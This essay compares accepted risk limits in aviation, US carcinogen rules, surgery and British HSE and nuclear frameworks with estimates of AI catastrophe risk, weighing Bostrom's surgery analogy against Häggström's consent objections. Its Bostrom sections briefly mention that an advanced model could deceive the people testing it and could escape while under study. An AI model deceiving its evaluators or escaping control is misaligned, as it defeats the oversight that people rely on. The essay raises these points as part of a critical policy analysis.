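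### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel also claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial flight by expert forecasters' estimates, and that it is 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. He compares the risk to five large airliners (Boeing Dreamliners) crashing every day.

The article doesn't show the calculation, but it is possible to get very close to both numbers. Noetel says forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Those figures match the results of a forecasting tournament, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and had a separate question about extinction. The table below assumes a population of 8 billion, assumes that exactly a tenth of humanity dies in any catastrophe short of extinction, and spreads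 the deaths over 75 years.

| | Skilled forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, including extinction | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from lesser catastrophes | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | about 590,000 | about 4.2 million |
| Multiple of the 150 deaths a year that Noetel gives for flying | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

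This is a reconstruction, and Noetel may have done it differently. But 590,000 deaths a year is also about five full Dreamliners a day, so the claim almost certainly compares yearly deaths worldwide, rather than comparing AI with the risk of boarding one plane.

Spread over everyone alive, the forecasters' estimate of 590,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,500 for each person. Someone would have to take about 2,200 flights a year, or six a day, to face the same risk from flying. But if a flight lasts two hours, an hour in an airliner is about twice as dangerous as an hour of living with AI.

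The hourly comparison is misleading because people spend few hours in planes but would be exposed to AI every hour of the year. Yearly deaths are a more sensible measure for a limit on total harm. But the same forecast can imply that AI is thousands of times more dangerous than flying or half as dangerous, depending on the unit, so the multiple means little unless the unit is stated.

The figure for flying is also somewhat low. Learmount, in *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, counts 420 deaths in airline accidents in 2025. Using that count would reduce the 4,000 to about 1,400, which hardly changes the conclusion.

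The forecasts are a much bigger source of doubt. In a 2023 survey on existential risk by the same institute, the wording of a question changed respondents' estimates by a factor of 750,000, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The forecasts also cover the whole period to 2100, and much of the danger may come from systems nobody has built yet, whereas Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk.

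### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

In September 2026 the comparison with flying became part of a much wider argument. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views, Axios reported. Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% in support of that post. The simplest version of the comparison is that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, so nobody should accept such odds from AI.

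Axios itself used a more careful version. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. A passenger who heard this could sensibly stay on today's plane, but would want someone to stop Boeing from putting the next one into service. This version is closer to the situation with AI, where the worst estimates are mostly about future systems. The FAA's rule is also meant for this situation, since a manufacturer has to show that a plane is safe enough before it carries passengers.

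Both versions are too favorable to AI companies in one respect. An airline passenger can decline to board, but a person who never uses AI would still die if AI caused human extinction. A more accurate analogy would be a plane carrying all of humanity, with a few companies deciding whether it takes off.

Defenders of AI development can reply that 10% is a judgement about something unprecedented, while airlines' accident rates come from counting flights. Axios noted that inside a lab the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But that uncertainty shouldn't be very reassuring. Most people would still get off a plane if an engineer said that nobody really knew whether it would crash and that 10% was a best guess.

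Their better reply is that the comparison leaves out the purpose of the trip. It's easy to refuse a dangerous flight to the beach when another plane leaves that evening. Someone trapped on an island with an erupting volcano might accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing. People who expect AI to cure most diseases think humanity is in a position a little like this, because many people will die of those diseases without it.

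Even on the island, the decision to board depends on how fast the lava is moving and whether a safer plane is coming. For AI, the safer plane would be a later system that developers understood better, and four in five of the Australians in Noetel's survey said they would wait ten years for a tenfold cut in the risk. A company may answer that if it waits, a rival will go ahead first and expose everyone to the risk. That gives reason to doubt that one company can make people safe by stopping alone, but it also supports a rule that holds back every company's system until it is safe.

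## Cancer-causing chemicals: limits from one in a thousand to one in a million

American regulators' limits on cancer risk from chemicals differ by a factor of 1,000. They have mostly treated a risk to workers as worth regulating once it reaches one in a thousand over a working life, but they set the limit at one in a million over a lifetime for people who eat meat from animals treated with drugs. Both limits concern the same disease in the same country, so fewer differences could justify this gap than could justify the one between British transport and Swiss tunnels.

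### The benzene decision

Benzene, which can make up 2% of petrol, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes safety rules for American workplaces, cut the limit on benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not shown that anyone gets leukaemia at 10 parts per million. Its policy for every carcinogen was to presume that no dose was safe unless there was clear proof otherwise, and to set the lowest limit the industry could meet and still survive.

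The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the main opinion, held that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk, and that OSHA must find a "significant" risk before regulating. He wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant". He left OSHA to decide about risks between these two, which differ by a factor of a million.

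OSHA has since generally used one in a thousand as its benchmark, according to *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995). Trade unions complained that OSHA and some industry lawyers had come to treat that level of risk as too small to bother with, although Stevens had offered it as one that people might reasonably want to reduce.

The risk in the benzene case may not have been far below one in a thousand. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over 45 years of work, that comes to about 1 in 2,000 for each worker. Stevens objected that OSHA had never decided whether the risk was big enough to regulate, but he didn't rule that it was too small.

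An AI company could cite this case to argue that a government must show a significant danger before it restricts a model. Russell wants the reverse, with developers proving safety before release. Stevens noted that Congress had put the burden of proof on industry for some toxic substances. Even under the benzene test, a regulator has to show only that the risk is probably significant, not that a disaster is likely, and it may make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. Someone who took Hinton's 10% at all seriously would easily put the risk above one in a thousand, though a court might want more evidence than an informal estimate.

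### From cattle drugs to hazardous waste

The one-in-a-million figure began as a way around a ban. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Merrill explains in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that the ban applied no matter how small the risk or how useful the additive. In the 1960s Congress made an exception for drugs given to farm animals, such as the growth promoter DES, as long as "no residue" remained in the food.

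Chemists kept getting better at finding residues, so a drug could be legal one year and illegal the next without any change in the meat. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks recalls objecting to this as an FDA scientist in 1974. The agency needed a level of risk small enough to count as none.

In 1961, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute suggested defining "safe" as a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer. They needed a definition to work out how many laboratory animals a safety test requires. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that when someone asked Mantel how they had picked the number, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

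For drugs given to food-producing animals, the FDA proposed a cancer risk limit of 1 in 100 million in 1973 and loosened it to one in a million in 1977. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of historical notes, quotes the agency as calling the original figure "unduly limiting". The agency wanted a risk that would not significantly increase cancer but was otherwise "as high as possible", so that farmers could use the drugs. It had difficulty choosing between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and took the more cautious number. Rodricks calls this a policy choice rather than a scientific one. The one-in-a-million limit is still in force, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987).

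Other agencies then copied the FDA's figure of one in a million. Kelly, a toxicology consultant, telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Greenpeace and many others to ask where the figure came from, and none of them could document its origin. One official said "My mind is a complete blank", and another said "You really shouldn't be asking these questions". She mainly objects that the FDA had meant a risk that was "essentially zero", whereas later regulators treated it as the most anyone should accept. She compares this to noticing that a car moving at one mile an hour is effectively parked, and then making one mile an hour the speed limit.

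Kelly's history is good evidence that the one-in-a-million figure didn't come from science, but it doesn't show that the figure is a bad threshold for ignoring a risk. Shrader-Frechette (2024), a philosopher of science, holds that recent work by Finkel and Johnson, who asked people for their judgements about risk, supports using the figure this way. A regulator who borrows it for AI should also use it only to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. A risk above one in a million would deserve attention, and the regulator would still have to decide whether to allow it.

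### The EPA's range

The EPA, which deals with pollution of air, water and land, mostly uses a range instead of a single number. When it cleans up abandoned waste sites under the Superfund programme, it accepts a lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Kelly notes that one in a million is officially a "point of departure" for discussing each site.

The clean air rules show most clearly what the two ends are for. According to Sadowitz and Graham, the EPA protects even the most exposed person from a risk above 1 in 10,000, whatever the cost. It then tries to get as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. The looser limit is therefore meant for the few people who live closest to the source.

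Other EPA programmes fell outside this range when Sadowitz and Graham surveyed them in 1995. Limits for drinking water depended on the best available technology. For radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, the agency recommended action only when the lifetime risk reached 1 in 100.

Different limits can also have similar effects. In 1993 the NRC compared its lifetime risk limit for radiation, about 1 in 1,000, with the EPA's range and concluded that the practical result was "largely the same". The EPA sets ambitious limits and then grants exceptions, while the NRC sets looser limits and requires operators to do better where they reasonably can. The NRC now proposes to replace that requirement, known as ALARA. If the replacement is weaker, the difference between the two agencies' limits will matter more.

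### What 132 decisions had in common

Regulators' decisions were more orderly than this history suggests. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) collected 132 federal decisions about carcinogens whose risk an agency had estimated beforehand. For each decision, they recorded the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, the expected number of cancers and whether the agency had acted.

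| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | When few cancers were expected in total | When the whole US population was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | about 4 in 1,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

In between, agencies mostly acted when doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, though Travis and colleagues had cost figures for only 23 chemicals.

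The number of expected cancers predicted regulation much better than the number of people exposed did by itself. This makes sense, because a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk means one cancer among 10,000 people but 23,000 among 230 million. The EPA used this reasoning when it declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. It admitted that the risk to the nearest people was relatively high, but it expected very few deaths in total.

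The pattern is limited as evidence because nearly all the decisions behind the table date from the Reagan administration, and the table leaves out chemicals that no agency had assessed. Travis and colleagues also had to add 19 decisions about workers to cover cases where a few people faced a high risk.

Travis and colleagues found agencies surprisingly consistent, whereas Sadowitz and Graham found no "coherent or uniform process". Both could be right, because Travis and colleagues studied how large a risk had to be before an agency acted, and Sadowitz and Graham studied how much risk remained under the resulting standards. The consistency is also fairly loose, since for chemicals that reach the whole country, the agencies' behaviour was predictable only when the risk fell outside a range whose upper end was 300 times its lower end.

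### Seventy years or one

Limits on cancer risk usually cover a lifetime, while limits on accident risk usually cover a year. Regulators commonly convert a lifetime limit to a yearly one by dividing by 70. The table also includes the NRC's goal for cancer deaths near reactors, and assumes a working life of 45 years.

| Limit | Over a lifetime | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's benchmark for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
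| Loose end of the EPA's range | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Strict end of the EPA's range | 1 in a million | 1 in 70 million |
| NRC's goal for cancer deaths | about 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The NRC's goal of 1 in 500,000 per year is a little looser than the EPA's 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime, although it looks 50 times stricter if the time periods are ignored. Britain's upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 45 times looser than OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life.

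A food law's limit of "one in a million" covers a 70-year lifetime, so an AI rule that used it as a yearly limit would allow 70 times too much risk. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, so a lifetime limit has to be divided by seven to be compared with it.

### Which differences make sense

The usual defence of looser limits for workers is that they get something in return. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe a presumption that workers will accept more risk because they gain an income. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, adds that a company with dangerous jobs must pay more to fill them, whereas a polluter has no contract with the people downwind.

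The argument that workers accept risk in exchange for pay works only if they know the risk. Government researchers found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. Those workers could hardly have bargained over this danger, because studies mostly did not begin to confirm it until the late 1960s. The argument is stronger for researchers at AI companies, who know about the warnings and earn a lot, but it gives no reason to apply a worker's limit to everyone else.

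Feasibility is a reasonable basis for some limits, because people need drinking water and a town can't remove contaminants that no filter will catch. But regulators who base a limit on feasibility assume that the activity will continue. OSHA looked for the lowest benzene limit that the industry could survive. If a regulator did the same for frontier AI and nobody knew how to make a system safe, the limit would permit whatever danger remained.

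The limits are strict partly because the risk estimates are cautious. Regulators typically assume the highest plausible exposure and apply the same linear no-threshold model that the NRC uses for radiation. For saccharin, the FDA estimated 1,200 cancer deaths a year but said the real number lay anywhere between zero and 1,200. According to a critique published by the Cato Institute, the exaggeration could be several orders of magnitude. So when the calculated risk is one in a million, the real risk is often much lower. Hubinger's figure is his own judgement rather than an upper bound, so comparing it directly with a chemical limit probably makes AI look safer than it should.

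Some differences between limits come from statutes and would be hard to defend otherwise. Until 1996, the EPA could weigh benefits against risks when it allowed a cancer-causing pesticide on raw food. But if the pesticide became more concentrated during processing, the Delaney Clause required zero risk in the processed food. Congress then replaced both rules with a single standard, which Turner (2011), a lawyer, reads as a limit of one in a million.

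The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, thought that differences in legislation usually explained seemingly inconsistent decisions. Sadowitz and Graham disagree. They think that strong personalities and bureaucracy shaped the numerical limits at least as much as Congress did. Most statutes give only a verbal standard, such as "an ample margin of safety", and leave the number to officials. Sadowitz and Graham's best evidence is hazardous waste, where one EPA office used several different limits under the same statute. Critics also complain that regulators are stricter with synthetic chemicals than with natural ones.

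### Borrowing "the environmental standard" for AI

Someone who wanted AI to meet the EPA's standard would first have to choose between the two ends of its range, which are a hundred times apart. The choice hardly matters if Hubinger's estimate is right, because 1% a year is 450 times even OSHA's benchmark for workers. But if the yearly risk of extinction is one in a million, it would pass at the loose end of the EPA's range and be 70 times too high at the strict end.

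The strict end of the range, one in a million, is the better choice if the EPA's reasons apply to extinction. The agency allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 for a few people near the source but wants most people to face far less. With extinction, everyone faces the same risk as the most exposed person. The decisions that Travis and colleagues reviewed also support the stricter limit, since agencies were stricter when more deaths were expected.

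But none of these limits deals with a single event that kills everyone. Suppose eight billion people each run a separate one-in-a-million lifetime risk of fatal cancer. About 8,000 of them will die of it over 70 years, and everyone else will carry on. Now suppose there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion die together over the same period. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, so the limits on chemicals would treat the two cases alike, though most people wouldn't. Someone who thinks the second case is worse would want a stricter limit for it, but the rules on carcinogens give no basis for deciding how much stricter.

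Regulators can also correct a chemical limit after setting it. Stevens pointed out that OSHA could keep testing workers exposed to less than the limit. This would give the agency "a constant check" on its assumptions and grounds to tighten the rule if it was too lax. One reason for tolerating a small risk of cancer is that, if the estimate was wrong, doctors will notice while most of the people exposed are still alive.

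## Medicine: accepting high risks for the patient's own benefit

Doctors give treatments that are far more likely to kill someone than any reactor, airliner or pesticide that regulators would allow. They can do this because the patient is already in danger, stands to gain from the treatment, and consents to it. Medicine is the most useful precedent for people who think AI's benefits justify a large risk, because doctors will accept more risk when the benefit is greater.

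### An operation, a cancer treatment and a vaccine

An acute type A aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, close to the heart. The heart surgeon David (2025), in *Surgery for acute type A aortic dissection*, puts the death rate at about 2% an hour. The operation to repair the tear is also dangerous. In a German registry of 2,137 patients, 16.9% died within 30 days, as did 43.4% of those with three organ systems short of blood.

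Surgeons operate on proximal aortic dissection despite the high risk of death because leaving it untreated is riskier. According to *Hybrid Technologies for Reconstruction of Proximal Aortic Dissection*, older figures from an international registry show that 26% of patients died with surgery and 58% without it. Part of that gap may be because surgeons don't operate on some of the frailest patients, but the untreated disease kills about half of patients within a day.

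Some cancer treatments carry a smaller but still large risk. In CAR T-cell therapy, a laboratory alters a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer. *Organ complications after CD19 CAR T-cell therapy for large B cell lymphoma* followed 492 European patients. Within a year, 5.2% had died of something other than the lymphoma, such as an infection or a side effect of the therapy. But only 53.5% were still alive, and tumour growth had caused most of the deaths.

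CAR T cell therapy may itself lead to cancer. *Myeloid neoplasms after CD19-directed CAR T cells therapy* reports that 10% of the patients who responded to the treatment developed a new disease of the bone marrow or blood within four years, though earlier chemotherapy may have contributed. The FDA's limit on cancer risk from drug residues in meat is one in a million, which is 100,000 times lower.

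Vaccines go to healthy people, many of whom would never have become seriously ill, so regulators tolerate much less risk from them. In May 2022 the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine because of a rare clotting disorder that had killed nine Americans, about one death for every two million doses. The dissection operation is roughly 350,000 times as deadly. For most people the vaccine was still much safer than catching Covid unvaccinated, but they could get other vaccines that didn't carry this risk.

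So medicine has no single risk limit to copy for AI. Doctors compare each treatment's likely outcome with those of the alternatives, including no treatment, and they also consider the risk of delay. David notes that sending a dissection patient to a specialist centre may make the operation safer but still cause more deaths overall. If 2% of surviving patients die each hour before surgery, a ten-hour delay would kill about 18%, slightly more than the operation does.

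### Bostrom's surgery argument

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation on a heart patient who will otherwise die. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

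His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

1. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. That is a global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded.
2. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.
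3. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the chance of this is *x*, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% figure is only the risk below which launching would raise life expectancy on these assumptions. Bostrom has warned that it isn't meant as an acceptable level of risk, and the paper adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But the figure is easy to misread that way, because the paper labels its break-even figures "acceptable AI-risk" and its abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

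The 97% also depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. If people discount future years by 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even chance of catastrophe falls to 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even chance would be 33% even without discounting.

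### How long to wait for a safer operation

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that research cuts this risk by 5% a year. His formulas then give these results:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
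| People discount future years by 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| The same discounting, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Both of these, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 9.1 years | 31% |

Discounting favours a longer wait because it shrinks the reward, while a better life afterwards favours a shorter wait. In each case the wait ends while the risk is still very high, because people keep dying while they wait. In the top row, the wait ends after 8.8 years. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose a 68% chance of a very long life, which roughly cancels the gain.

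The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom gets it by assuming that a person with 40 years left has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying every year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.8% of the population a year. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, but a lower rate in the early years means fewer people die while waiting, so the best wait is longer than the table suggests. AI is also much less urgent for most people than surgery is for a patient with a torn aorta. *Factors affecting acute aortic dissection mortality* reports that the death rate after dissection surgery in the international registry fell from 25% to 18%, but no patient could have waited years for that improvement, while most of humanity could wait years for AI to become safer.

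Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. But in his models, all the risk of catastrophe comes at launch. A system able to kill everyone might also escape while researchers were studying it, and rushing to build one would make that danger come sooner.

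One model of safety tests assumes that more dangerous systems fail them more often. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that such tests stop working once a model is clever enough to deceive the people running them. Surgeons don't face this problem when they read a scan of the aorta, because an organ can't deceive them.

### Consent

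A heart patient can refuse the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

In his 2025 paper, Häggström doesn't ask for the informed consent that doctors need, because giving everyone a veto would let a single refusal stop any project that affects many people. Hansson holds that without a veto people can't opt out, so they haven't given informed consent. Häggström settles for democratic consent, which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood it, and he saw neither in 2025.

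A majority vote would still be much weaker than a patient's consent, because the people who voted no would run the same risk as everyone else. Approving superintelligence by vote would be more like licensing a reactor than agreeing to an operation. Governments do impose risks such as a reactor's on people who object, but they try to keep those risks very small.

Surgeons also operate on unconscious patients, on the assumption that they would want to live. That doesn't justify presuming humanity's consent to AI risk, because people can answer for themselves. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused even a 1% risk for a reward that included 20 extra years of life, whereas in Bostrom's simplest model those years alone would outweigh any risk below 33%. Häggström suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect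 of living to 1,000.

Bostrom replies that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that the analysis is useful whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the calculation is advice to a patient who hasn't agreed to anything yet.

People would also have reason to disagree about the launch date, and unlike heart patients, who can have their operations on different days, they would all be subject to the same one. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people, and he thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour moving faster. Under his formula, with no discounting and a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, an immediate launch is best for someone with ten years left to live, and a wait of about 15 years is best for someone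 with 60.

Patients usually consent to one operation at a time, while AI companies keep releasing models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, and Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, likewise found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's figure to each new model separately. With a 2% risk at each release, the total chance of extinction after 35 releases would be just over 50%.

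### Future people, uncertain benefits and other cures

A patient's death in surgery leaves the rest of humanity alive, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. Bostrom's model leaves out this difference because it counts only people now alive. He notes that his probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore has the same value in the model as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors of the second could have children.

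Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not. He also says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but studied it separately because it may be part of the truth. His 2003 work, which counted future people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

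Häggström thinks this separation lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions after publishing them, and he dreads policymakers reading the paper. He is right to worry about the presentation, since the abstract opens by stating the surgery comparison as fact before mentioning that the analysis considers only existing people. But that restriction also appears in the subtitle, and many people who want faster AI progress do reason mainly about those alive today, so working out what follows from their view is useful even for someone who rejects it.

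The benefits of superintelligence are much less certain than those of heart surgery, where doctors can look at what happened to thousands of earlier patients. But in the simplest model, the break-even risk can remain high even when the benefits are unlikely. Suppose a successful superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 more years of life, and that otherwise they would live the 40 more years they already expect. The break-even risk would still be 77%. If the chance were one in a hundred, it would be 25%.

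Only very strong doubts about the benefits would therefore defeat the argument. But weaker doubts are still a reason to distrust the method, because a big enough promised benefit could justify almost any danger. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He accounts for this with a formula based on studies of how people value ordinary lengths of life, which may be a poor guide to how they would value centuries.

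People might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine could justify a much later launch. In his example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence. He thinks progress has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results apply to a patient with only one possible cure. Doctors wouldn't recommend a risky operation without checking for other treatments, and the FDA restricted a vaccine that killed one person in two million partly because other vaccines were available.

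### Which of medicine's conditions AI meets

The condition AI comes closest to meeting is that the patient is already in danger. Everyone alive will eventually die, and the very ill will die soon. But humanity as a whole doesn't have a fatal disease, and a healthy 25-year-old deciding about superintelligence is more like someone offered a vaccine than someone with a torn aorta.

AI might meet the condition that the patient benefits, if the cures work and reach people who don't own the technology. It doesn't meet the condition of consent, and even a majority vote wouldn't fully change that. Medical researchers also try a new drug on a small number of volunteers before doctors give it to thousands of patients. AI developers can't use this safeguard for a risk of extinction, because they can't limit the risk to volunteers.

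The medical precedent supports counting the people who would die without AI and comparing the launch of an AI system with waiting and with other cures, but not imposing the level of risk accepted in surgery on people who have refused it. The precedent applies fully to a cancer drug designed by an AI system, because a dying patient can take or refuse the drug without endangering anyone else.

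## Britain's tolerability limits and the claim that regulators agree

British regulators set different limits for people who take a risk for pay and people who have it imposed on them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the public. It calls a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable" for either group. Risks between these levels must be reduced until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

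HSE first wrote this framework for nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because people had too little information to judge nuclear safety for themselves. HSE published them in 1988, revised them in 1992 after a second inquiry, and extended them in 2001 to the other workplace hazards it regulates. The main evidence that regulators agree about how much risk to tolerate is that the framework's lowest figure, one in a million a year, also appears in the rules of many other countries and industries.

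### How HSE chose its numbers

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks workers already ran. It explained in 1992 that a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of workers in British industry ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more.

For the public, HSE thought the limit should clearly be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000. It remarked that this matched, "as it happens", the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, so it seems to have used road deaths to check the number rather than to derive it.

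The one-in-a-million figure also came from everyday comparisons. HSE noted that people face about this risk of being electrocuted at home without worrying about it or changing how they behave. In 2001 it added that the yearly risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, so an extra one in a million raises it by only one part in ten thousand. It also pointed out that some things that pose this much risk save more lives than they take, as electricity does by providing heat and running life-support machines.

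These comparisons show roughly how large the limits should be, but they would support 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 2 million just as well. HSE calls the figures guidelines to be "interpreted with commonsense".

Michael Barnes, who ran the second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general but made Barnes's figure its benchmark for new nuclear power stations, partly because new stations could broadly achieve it. Barnes also suggested that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average could change depending on whether it included temporary staff or people who never worked with radiation.

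### How regulators use the limits

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In the year to spring 2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers and 1 in 13,000 people in farming, forestry and related trades died in accidents at work. Both rates are far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

HSE mostly relies on established good practice, which it expects operators to follow whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if someone uses it for only a few minutes. HSE may also act on risks below its lowest limit. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced an above-average risk.

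Somebody who applies only the upper limits to AI is therefore using the part of the framework that matters least in practice. Frontier AI has little established good practice, and for hazards like that HSE looks for other ways to reduce the risk. HSE may find an activity intolerable if the risk is so high, and so hard to control, that nobody could be confident that reasonable precautions would work. A frontier AI system might fail that test even if nobody could agree on a probability of catastrophe.

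The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses Britain's reactors, uses the same two figures for the public. According to Koessler and colleagues, it treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. But the consultancy Risktec explains in *The new safety assessment principles* that the nuclear regulator renamed its numerical "basic safety limits" as "basic safety levels", and an operator may now exceed one if it has an extremely robust argument that the risk is ALARP.

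A draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) also lets inspectors focus on the harm a plant could do, rather than on how likely that harm is, when the potential harm is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. This approach suits AI better than the limits do, since people disagree much more about the probability of an AI catastrophe than about how bad it would be.

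The British framework is also about to change. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. It also recommended dropping the rule that operators can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate. Operators would instead take measures that are "proportionate" to the level of risk, according to the new test quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. The government has accepted all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. Anyone who copies the present version of ALARP for AI may therefore soon have a stricter test than Britain's.

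One of the taskforce's aims was to bring British risk tolerability "into line with the rest of the world", according to World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*. This suggests that regulators did not already agree.

### One in a million as a shared limit

The best evidence for agreement is in Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). Sandia surveyed limits from around the world to help American railway regulators decide how to judge the risk of trains carrying natural gas. The report lists about two dozen limits on individual risk from regimes that use a single cut-off. Nine of them are exactly one in a million a year, including limits in the Netherlands, Western Australia, Malaysia and Santa Barbara County, California. Other regimes, like Britain's, have an upper and a lower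 limit. Half of the lower limits in the survey are also one in a million, including those of the London Underground and the International Maritime Organization.

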